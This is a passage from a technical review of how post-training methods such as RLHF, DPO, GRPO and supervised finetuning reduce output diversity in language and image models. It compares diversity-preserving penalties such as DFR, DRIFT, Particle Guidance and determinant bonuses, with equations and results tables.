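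An entropy term passes this test by design, because maximizing entropy lowers the logits of outputs with probability above e^(−H), where H is the entropy, and raises the logits of those below. In the example, one gradient ascent step of size 1 on the entropy changes the probabilities to 0.515, 0.360, 0.114 and 0.011.

If training drew samples from the model itself and pushed them all down equally, the flattening from common outputs would on average exactly cancel the squeezing from rare ones. Drawing the rejected samples from the model is therefore not enough to preserve diversity, because the effect depends on which samples are rejected. Rejecting a dominant wrong answer spreads probability out, but when the dominant answer is correct, rejecting rare wrong answers concentrates probability further.

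This helps explain conflicting results from reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on a model's wrong answers improved accuracy while preserving diversity. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that such training slowed the concentration of probability on the top token but did not stop it. With fresh samples and plain gradient steps, training only on correct answers would have the same average effect, since correct answers gain exactly the probability that wrong ones lose. The slower concentration must come from departures from these conditions, such as sampling noise or weighting by length.

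Peng and colleagues therefore penalise a token in a wrong answer more heavily when it is the model's top choice. They also spread the reinforcement from correct answers over several likely tokens. In a small decision tree with six correct sequences, GRPO kept one, and adding an entropy bonus recovered all six but cut accuracy to 48%. Their method kept all six with 100% accuracy, though the test doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed.

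In DrPO, only the reference field produces net repulsion among the model's own images. The tangent kernel weakens this repulsion most between the images that the network couples most tightly.

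## Where language models lose diversity in post-training

The mechanisms described so far act during preference finetuning and reinforcement learning, but most language models first go through supervised finetuning, in which they learn to imitate example replies. Comparing a base model with the finished one can't show which stage reduced diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that the few studies of creative writing typically make only that comparison.

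Early evidence conflicted on which stage reduces diversity more. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made summaries less varied than supervised finetuning did, but found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the company Conjecture, instead reported that among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the supervised version collapsed more than the RLHF version.

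### Two lines of training from one base model

The open model Olmo 3 comes with a checkpoint from every training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure each stage separately. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 seven-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks.

The versions form three lines. The Think line was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the supervised Think model and was trained on another 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources and did not include reasoning. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The RL-Zero line skipped supervised finetuning and DPO and started reinforcement learning from the base model.

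The table shows how the mean distance between the answers' meanings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss came during supervised finetuning, before any preference training. The Instruct line's first figure combines a loss and a gain. The line started from the supervised Think model, which had already lost 62 points, and supervised finetuning on the Instruct data then restored 24. The same method reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. The likely reason is the number of teachers, but the datasets also differed in format and content, and nobody has varied the number of teachers alone.

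The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. The next table gives the distances themselves. A distance of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning.

| Task | Base | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
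| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

In mathematics, the supervised Think model lost more variety on easier problems. It kept 36% of the base model's variety on grade-school problems, which it solved 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems, which it solved half the time. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because easy problems have one dominant solution strategy. Difficulty doesn't explain the losses on other tasks, though. The same model kept only 25% of the variety on contested topics, which have no correct answer.

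DPO sometimes restored a little variety. It raised the Instruct line's distance on grade-school problems from 0.105 to 0.141, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078. On news summaries, however, DPO removed 71% of the variety the supervised Instruct model still had.

### Similar meanings in varied words

Post-training mostly reduced diversity of meaning. Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while a measure of distinct word sequences held steady or rose. A third measure uses a classifier to detect whether one answer contradicts another. By this measure, stories from both finished models still showed more contradiction than agreement, so the plots differ in some ways that the embedding distance misses. On contested topics, only the Think model's answers showed more contradiction than agreement.

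Some of the lost variety consisted of different mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance again using only correct answers. On tests of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. The narrowing among correct answers also makes repeated sampling less useful. On the grade-school problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4.

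They also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think model's answers less varied. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that variety did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for mathematics, where the distance on grade-school problems went from 0.051 to 0.052. But on all three summarisation tasks the distance roughly doubled, for example from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts. Quality dropped sharply on at least one of these tasks, so the extra variety may be largely bad summaries.

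### Supervised finetuning can narrow or broaden

Supervised finetuning minimises KL(p‖q), the forward KL from the distribution p that produced the training examples to the model q. This objective has no reward or β, and its optimum is p itself. If two similar teachers produced the examples, a model that learned p perfectly would be as narrow as they are. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of diversity to finetuning data with little variety, and found that this loss gets worse as models grow.

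If the data set the variety, then broad data should correct a model that is too narrow, and also one that is too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C(q) = Σ q(y)².

The collision ratio R = C(q)/C(p) compares the model with the people it should resemble. The model repeats itself too much if the ratio is above 1 and varies too much if it is below 1. For example, if people choose four answers equally often and the model chooses them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.52/0.25, or about 2.1.

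For survey questions, three of the four small chat models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programs, where a similarity kernel on code structure replaced exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. Finetuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

They also prove that

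|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

so a model that fits the data closely enough must have nearly the right collision probability. The guarantee is loose, since the KL divergence must fall to 0.01 to ensure a gap of at most 0.1. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that the model gives the right answers in the right proportions. If people split 80/20 and the model splits 20/80, the ratio is exactly 1.

Training a model on its own outputs does not always reduce its diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO with two such methods on grade-school mathematics. GRPO reduced token entropy, answer entropy and the number of unique answers, while the other two increased all three. These results had the same direction for every random seed. Because each problem has one correct answer, part of any fall in unique answers may reflect better accuracy.

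### How much of the loss comes from preference training

These results contradict any theory that attributes all the diversity loss to preference terms. In the Think line, supervised finetuning caused almost all of the loss. DPO's KL term then kept the model close to a reference that had already collapsed, so the term could not restore the lost diversity.

Preference training can still reduce diversity when a model has some left to lose. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 points, more than a third of the diversity that remained before it. This agrees with the theory but doesn't identify the mechanism, because a small β, likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect could each cause such a drop, and the measurements don't track β or the probabilities of particular modes.

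Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO has a weak effect on the Think line because the chosen and rejected answers are both close to the dominant mode. Similar answers have similar gradients, which nearly cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. This explains the weak effect better than the paper's own reason, which is that a small implicit reward gap between the answers makes the gradient small, but DPO multiplies each pair's gradient difference by a factor that is larger when the gap is small.

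### The effect of β

Several experiments that varied β agree with the prediction that collapse grows as β falls:

- *SuperHF* (2023) trained a LLaMA model with and without a KL penalty. Without it, the model earned the highest rewards but produced nearly identical completions. With a coefficient of 0.35, the completions stayed about as varied as the base model's, for slightly less reward.
- *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) found that lower values of β gave less varied outputs with DPO and with two related methods, IPO and KTO.
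- *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 in RLHF, which increased variety but lowered the alignment score.

These studies confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. For two equally likely modes with a reward gap of 0.1, raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 should lower the optimal odds from 7.4 to 3.8. Checking this would require the rewards and probabilities of identified modes, which average similarity scores don't provide.

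Olmo 3 looks like a counterexample. Its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, yet RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, and reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty lets a model recover modes that earlier stages suppressed. They had no version trained with the penalty, so their results don't test this.

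The reweighting flow suggests a simpler reason for the RL-Zero result: training changed little. The base model solved 56% of the grade-school problems, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%. Treated as probabilities, these figures imply that training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by at most 1.2. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, the KL-regularised optimum would increase the odds by the same factor at a β of about 5. A short run can therefore have the effect of a large β even when the nominal β is zero. Exact reweighting also preserves the proportions among correct answers that earn the same reward.

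Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then measured the models' tendency to give that side's answer to a neutral question (default collapse) and their ability to answer from either side on request (steerability).

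Both DPO and RLHF made the favoured side more dominant and the model harder to steer. For a given number of training steps, steerability fell further when the pull toward the reference model was weaker. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) The RLHF runs used the exact average reward and KL term over the available answers, which rules out the sampling noise that can make one of several equally good answers win.

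Supervised finetuning produced the same two losses. Within a small fraction of the first epoch, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, including those on topics absent from training. The training examples always gave one side's answer, so the objective again favors this outcome.

### Which modes shrink

According to the tilted distribution, modes with lower rewards should shrink unless the reference model favours them strongly enough to compensate. The cultural-value experiments are consistent with this. Dierking and colleagues trained separate models towards each side of six values, and the side favoured in training became dominant every time, even when the starting model leaned the other way. Each question had only two possible answers, and every label favoured the same side, except in some RLHF runs where 25% or 45% of the labels were flipped. The experiments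 therefore provide little evidence about how small reward gaps affect the balance among many modes.

In ordinary preference training, the reward gaps may have little to do with quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements per example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers people disagreed about, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. When β is small, such errors could determine which of several good modes survives.

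*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tracks two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, and finds that diversity in both collapses even under training methods designed to preserve it. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies implicit preferences for certain patterns. A method that protects variety in wording or embeddings could easily miss such patterns.

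Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even among answers with no reward gap between them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers a model gave to problems it had not yet solved. Every answer to such a problem is wrong and earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't directly favor one over another. The trained model still gave fewer different answers than the base model. The paper concludes that the loss of diversity on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones, as one would expect when all prompts share the same weights.

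### Lost modes or rare ones

In practice, reweighting favours modes already common, so rare ones should shrink or disappear. *BODHI* (2026) found this pattern when it grouped outputs by meaning. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards increased the share of the largest group and reduced the number of groups that appeared in the samples. In three of the four models tested, diversity of meaning fell more than diversity of wording.

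A group that disappears from a finite sample may still have some probability. Dierking and colleagues found that an apparently lost mode can return quickly. Their final Llama models almost never passed the steering test and failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side. After a few updates on recognition questions alone, both scores rose above 90%, while the models' default answers stayed mostly the same. The recognition and steering questions have similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between the two tasks. Even so, the fast recovery suggests that the models had kept most of the ability.

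*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured the diversity of finished models by sampling ten answers per prompt from 20 of them and counting the answers that a user would find usefully different. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers. In the Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.7 at two billion parameters to 3.0 at 27 billion. The count also rises when the additional answers are poor. The smallest Llama model had the highest count, 6.7, but scored lower than the largest Llama model once the measure took quality into account.

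Different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of prompts. For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the models look more alike than they are. They compared answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. A real effect remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unknown how much more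 repetitive the models are than people.

Their reanalysis also found that more modes survive than the original study suggested. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated the effect with metaphors about time, which seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 of the original study's responses, rivers appeared in 90%, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, along with many rarer images. The main problem is therefore that the modes have very unequal weights. At these rates, a user who draws ten answers has only a 37% chance of seeing a thief.

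Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found the same pattern in 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, although each could rhyme thousands of different words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31–50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. Part of this difference comes from the size of the collections. The human collection has only 1,442 poems, and a larger collection contains many more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

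Some habits are specific to one model family. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26–53% of its poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Such differences could come from pretraining, supervised examples or rewards. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, as did the studies of similarity between models. Determining whether post-training created the dominance of rivers and light or only preserved it would require measuring the weights of the same modes in the base model.

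## Diversity terms tested in image models

Reward training can remove nearly half of an image model's variety within 60 updates. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on GenEval scores. The mean DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps, then settled around 0.16. Over the same 30 steps, ImageReward, a learned preference score not used in training, rose from 0.84 to 1.12. ImageReward rates one image at a time, so it does not measure variety across images.

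*ReNFT* (2026) reports similar losses with another training method, DiffusionNFT. Diversity fell from 0.242 to 0.119 with PickScore as the reward and from 0.339 to 0.149 with GenEval. A repair stage after training raised diversity by 55–59% and lowered the reward by about 1%, but diversity remained well below its starting level.

An entropy bonus of the kind used for text has no effect in methods such as Flow-GRPO, which generate an image in many steps. Each step adds noise of a preset size to a mean that the network predicts. The entropy of the step depends only on the size of the noise, so training cannot change it. The predicted means can still converge, which makes the finished images more alike. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, prove that the step entropy is constant and show that images still grew more alike during training. They instead use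 a similar quantity computed on features from a perceptual encoder, which improved the trade-off between quality and diversity on two image models.

### Repulsion while sampling

The simplest way to add repulsion leaves the trained model alone. Particle Guidance, which Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, introduced for diffusion models, generates n images together and adds to each one's motion the force

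−α ∇ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where α is the strength of the repulsion and the slope is taken with respect to xᵢ. The rest of the motion follows the slope of the model's log density, as in ordinary sampling.

SVGD averages the slopes at neighbouring particles, whereas Particle Guidance uses each particle's own slope at the current noise level. Early in sampling, the noise blurs the modes together, so the particles can spread out before barriers form between the modes.

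With Stable Diffusion, Particle Guidance gave more varied images of comparable quality. It also cut the median error of the best earlier method for the three-dimensional shapes of small molecules by 13% on average. However, the images no longer follow the model's distribution. Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) observe in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* that repulsion pushes images away from realistic ones and leaves visible artefacts. They start from negatively correlated noise and use interactions that don't change the distribution of an individual image as long as the images in the batch are independent. On three models, this gave better images than earlier particle guidance at equal diversity.

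Repulsion at sampling time doesn't help a user who requests only one image. It also can't easily restore compositions that finetuning has left with almost no probability, because the model's gradient barely points toward them. Preserving those compositions requires changing the training.

### Turning a penalty on the distribution into a reward

Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), the method that Passaro and colleagues propose, adds a penalty R(q) on the whole distribution to the usual objective:

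E_q[r(x)] − λ R(q) − β KL(q‖p_ref).

R must be convex, which means that the penalty on a mixture of two distributions never exceeds the same mixture of their penalties. At the optimum, the first variation of the objective is the same for every output, since otherwise moving a little probability would improve it. Solving that condition gives

q\*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(r_eff(x; q\*)/β), where r_eff(x; q) = r(x) − λ (δR/δq)(x).

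This is the tilted distribution with an extra reward for each sample, equal to minus λ times the first variation of the penalty. The extra reward depends on q\*, so the equation defines q\* in terms of itself. Convexity guarantees a single solution, and training approaches it by computing the extra reward from the current model.

Suppose the penalty is λR, where R is half the chance that two samples come from the same mode. The first variation of R at an image x is the probability of the mode that contains x, so the penalty lowers each image's effective reward by λ times its mode's share. For two modes that are equally likely under the reference, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the shares are 99.995% and 0.005% without the penalty, and 73% and 27% with λ = 0.2. As β goes to zero, the weaker mode's share approaches ½(1 − 0.1/λ), which is 25% here, whereas with only the KL term it goes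 to zero.

Passaro and colleagues implement DFR by changing one line of RAM, a form of reward-weighted regression that weights each image by its advantage. For each prompt, RAM generates 24 images and computes their advantages from the task reward. DFR adds λ times each image's diversity reward, measured relative to the group's average, to its advantage before the usual update.

DFR raises or lowers each image's probability according to the value of the first variation, so it needs no gradient through the reward or the image encoder. A particle method would instead move each image along the gradient of the first variation.

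Using the MMD's first variation as a reward also makes distant modes less of a problem. In the earlier example with modes at ±2, the model put 20% of its probability on the left mode instead of 50%, and the Gaussian-kernel MMD flow barely corrected this. As a reward, the first variation scores an image on the left 0.6 higher than one on the right, and this difference doesn't shrink as the modes move apart. But a mode can receive this bonus only if the model still samples it, and a mode with 1% of the probability appears in only 21% of groups of 24 images.

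### Three penalties and what they detect

The MMD version of DFR replaces the Gaussian kernel with a power of distance. Its diversity reward is

E_{x′∼q} ‖x − x′‖^b − E_{y∼p_ref} ‖x − y‖^b, with b = 1.75.

The first term rewards an image for being far from the model's other images, and the second penalises it for being far from the reference model's images. DrPO's reference field combines repulsion and attraction in the same way. DFR measures distances between the compressed representations in which SD3.5-M generates images, without a separate encoder. It uses eight reference images per prompt.

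The distance-power kernel has no bandwidth to choose. A narrow Gaussian kernel in a high-dimensional space would score all images as equally dissimilar, so the reward would carry no information. If the distance-power kernel's gradient moved the particles, the force between two of them would grow as their distance to the power 0.75 instead of fading as they moved apart.

The second version penalises the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. For a single feature f, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reward is

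−2(μ_q − μ_ref) f − (1 − σ_ref/σ_q)(f − μ_q)².

If the model's standard deviation is half the reference's, the second term becomes +(f − μ_q)², so unusual images get a higher reward. The third version rewards an image for having a low average DreamSim similarity to the rest of its group. It only pushes images apart and doesn't pull them towards the reference.

These penalties respond very differently to the same loss of diversity. The table uses a reference with three equally likely clusters on a line at −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. It shows how much each measure changes when one cluster disappears or all three narrow. Values can be compared only within a row, because λ sets the overall scale.

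| Measure | Middle cluster lost | Outer cluster lost | Every cluster half as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p_ref) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| MMD² with b = 1.75 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.033 | 0.35 | 0.00002 |
| Mean squared distance between samples | Up 49% | Down 62% | Down 1% |

The last row corresponds to the DreamSim version, because its distance is half the squared distance between normalised features. The DreamSim version would reward a model for dropping the middle cluster. The MMD and Fréchet penalties increase when that cluster is lost, but by less than a tenth as much as when an outer cluster is lost. All three distance-based measures barely change when the clusters narrow, whereas the KL divergence increases by about the same amount for all three kinds of loss. This is a good reason to add the new penalties to the KL term instead of replacing it.

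### DFR against a tuned KL penalty

SD3.5-M is a flow model. It generates an image by following a learned velocity from noise to the finished picture, and nobody can easily compute the KL divergence between two such models' images. Developers instead penalise

‖v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²,

the squared difference between the two models' velocities at an intermediate point x_t. With suitable weights over the generation time t, this velocity anchor gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. It can be large even when the final images have not changed, since two different paths can lead to the same distribution.

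Passaro and colleagues tuned RAM's anchor strength β and then compared models at equal task reward, since variety usually falls as training continues. For each of three training runs per setting, they took the first checkpoint that reached a given reward and generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts. Drift is the Fréchet distance between the finetuned model's images and the original model's images for the same prompt. The second task, OCR, rewards images for containing the requested text.

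| Model | GenEval 0.96: drift | GenEval 0.96: diversity | OCR 0.96: drift | OCR 0.96: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM with the best β | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| DFR, MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| DFR, Fréchet | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

The DreamSim version raises diversity the most on GenEval, by 29%. This recovers about 40% of the diversity that RAM lost, but diversity remains 25% below the original model's. The versions with a pull towards the reference generally reduce drift more and raise diversity less. On OCR, the MMD version's gain in diversity is within the variation between runs.

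Tuning β alone had a limited effect. On GenEval, raising β from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184 at a score of 0.95. At β = 4, the reward peaked and then declined, and not every run reached 0.95. At a score of 0.95, the DreamSim version had a diversity of 0.218 and took 8% longer to train than RAM at β = 3. The MMD version had a diversity of 0.200 and took 7% longer. The diversity rewards add only 3–9% to the time per step, but they slow the rise in task reward. Most of DFR's reported 36- to 41-fold speed advantage over Flow-GRPO comes from RAM.

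The choice of encoder affects which kinds of variety survive. DFR was trained with DINO, one of several encoders that DreamSim combines, while the table's diversity scores use another, OpenCLIP. On the OCR prompts, the DreamSim version scored 0.355 by the DINO measure, above the original model's 0.307, but stayed below the original by the OpenCLIP measure. Repulsion therefore increased variety in the features used for training without fully restoring it in the OpenCLIP features.

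Adding more task rewards didn't increase diversity. A released DiffusionNFT model trained on several preference scores as well as GenEval had a diversity of 0.102, compared with 0.109 for one trained on GenEval alone.

### Penalties for leaving the reference

Earlier work relied on keeping the model close to the reference model. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, first show why some constraint is necessary. Their method, reward-weighted regression, follows the reweighting flow with β = 0 when every round fits perfectly, so repeated rounds concentrate the model on its highest-reward image.

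They then limit the Wasserstein distance from the reference, using the bound

W₂²(q, p_ref) ≤ e^(2L) ∫₀¹ E‖v(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖² dt.

L limits how quickly the reference velocity can change between points. If the integral is small, the two models' images must be close in distribution. The bound can be very loose, since e^(2L) is about 22,000 at L = 5.

The training loss includes the integral of the squared velocity difference, multiplied by a coefficient. Passaro and colleagues point out that this is the same velocity anchor that others use to approximate the KL penalty. The two methods justify the same penalty with different bounds, so experiments with this "Wasserstein regularisation" test the usual anchor.

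The anchor prevented visible collapse. Fan and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even ones. Without the anchor, the digits became nearly identical. They became more varied as the anchor's coefficient rose to 0.8, with little loss of reward. With Stable Diffusion 3 and a prompt for a cat in the sky, three reward-weighted methods produced near-copies without the anchor and varied compositions with it. These comparisons rest mainly on sample pictures. The plots of reward against distance use the bound as the distance, so they show that training reduced the penalty but don't measure how many modes survived.

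Another option is to replace the KL divergence with a different f-divergence, which penalises some function f of the ratio q/p_ref. Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, derive the corresponding DPO loss for images:

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)),

where u_w and u_l are the values of q/p_ref for the preferred and rejected images. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives ordinary DPO. The choice of f also sets how strongly the loss raises the preferred image's ratio compared with how strongly it lowers the rejected one's. When u_w = 1.25 and u_l = 0.8, the first effect is 64% as strong as the second with reverse KL, 51% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 41% with forward KL. Changing to forward KL therefore puts more emphasis on suppressing rejected images.

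Sun and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven divergences and tested it on 400 prompts. Under every divergence, the CLIP similarity between images rose from 0.80 to 0.84 or 0.85, while pixel-level differences also rose. The subjects became more alike, but the details varied more. They recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it scored best on all four measures of human preference and did at least as well as reverse KL on most diversity measures. However, it also gave the highest CLIP similarity of the seven, 0.847.

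The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a penalty's shape from that of its strength. It includes only one trained model per divergence, and at the same β, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is half as strong as the others for small departures from the reference. The results do agree with the theory that changing the divergence alone doesn't prevent a loss of variety.

### DRIFT and the evidence on coverage

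DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, combines three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it trains on and keeps a subset whose rewards lie close together, to exclude outliers. It adds noise to the prompt's representation, mostly early in generation. It also rewards each image for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. Passaro and colleagues show that this reward equals the DreamSim version of DFR apart from scale, although DRIFT also clips it and standardises it separately.

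The diversity reward in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* changes the optimal policy, as DFR's equation shows, and the method depends on that change to preserve variety. The paper presents the reward as potential-based shaping and offers a proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But shaping bonuses cancel along a path only if the final potential is the same for every path. Here the final potential is the image's own diversity, which varies between images, so an ordinary extra reward remains.

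The next table gives results with PickScore as the training reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall measures coverage and equals 1 here for the base model. CADS perturbs the prompt at sampling time and involves no finetuning.

| Method | SD 1.5: reward | SD 1.5: DreamSim | SD 1.5: recall | SD3.5-M: reward | SD3.5-M: DreamSim | SD3.5-M: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
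| CADS | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

DRIFT reaches higher reward than either version of GRPO and keeps more DreamSim diversity, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 its recall is practically the same as GRPO's with a KL penalty. The paper's largest relative gain, 81%, is in recall on SD3.5-M, where the baselines were close to zero and DRIFT reaches only 0.17. CADS also shows a mismatch between distance and coverage, with images that are further apart than the base model's but cover only two thirds of the reference set.

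The other two changes also increased diversity in separate tests. At equal reward, training on the concentrated subset gave 9–31% more diversity than training on a subset with widely differing rewards. This comparison doesn't measure the gain over ordinary sampling. Adding prompt noise during training increased diversity by 3–15%, while adding it only at test time had no noticeable effect.

The methods differ in the kind of variety that their terms favour:

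| Method | Within-mode spread | Mode coverage | Closeness to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle Guidance | Pushes near-duplicates in a batch apart | Spreads a batch over modes that the model can still produce | No extra pull; strong repulsion can push images off the data |
| DFR, MMD | Very weak effect | Favours under-represented modes, especially outlying ones | Pulls towards reference images |
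| DFR, Fréchet | Acts only through overall variance | Cannot distinguish sets of modes with the same mean and covariance | Matches means and covariances |
| DFR, DreamSim, and DRIFT's diversity reward | Very weak effect | Favours modes that are far apart and may drop those in between | No pull |
| Velocity anchor | Resists narrowing | Has no term aimed at individual modes | Pulls the generation process towards the reference's |

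None of these experiments counted identified modes before and after training. The most direct evidence for DFR is a single set of pictures generated from a prompt for four clocks. The original SD3.5-M produced clocks in several colours, some with Roman numerals and some with Arabic. The model trained with DFR kept both kinds of variation, while the one trained with RAM alone lost them.

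## Diversity terms tested in language models

Text cannot move in small steps, so repulsion in a language model has to change the probability of each whole answer. Researchers have tried adding a diversity bonus to groups of sampled answers, much as DFR does for images, and replacing the divergence that keeps the model close to its reference model. Another method makes parts of the network repel one another.

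### Scoring a group of answers

GRPO already samples several answers per prompt, so a diversity bonus only needs a way to compare them. Suppose an embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1, and the dot product of two vectors is their similarity. If answers A and B are near-duplicates and C is very different, the similarity matrix might be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
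| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The next table compares this group with three near-duplicates, whose similarities are all 0.95, and with three distinct answers, whose similarities are all 0.35. In the last row, answers with a similarity above 0.9 count as one cluster.

| Score for the group | Three near-duplicates | A, B and C | Three distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
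| Determinant of the matrix | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.718 |
| Mean distance to the nearest answer, (1 − similarity)/2 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Mean share of the other answers that lie in another cluster | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The near-duplicates do worst on all four scores. Mean similarity does not distinguish the second group from the third, but their determinants differ by a factor of seven. The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embeddings, and this box is almost flat if one answer nearly repeats another.

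Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use the determinant in a method called DQO. They add α log det(L) to the group's total reward, where L is the similarity matrix and α sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm falls without limit as two answers become identical, so in practice they add 1 to each diagonal entry before taking the determinant. Each answer's bonus is then α times how much the log-determinant would fall if that answer were removed. With α = 1, the bonus in the example is 0.69 for C and 0.44 each for A and B.

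Chen and colleagues compared the scores by asking the model for a travel recommendation and drawing 100 answers after each kind of training. After GRPO, the model mostly repeated one city. With a bonus for mean pairwise distance, two cities dominated, because two widely separated clusters are enough to make the average distance large. The determinant bonus gave the widest range of cities.

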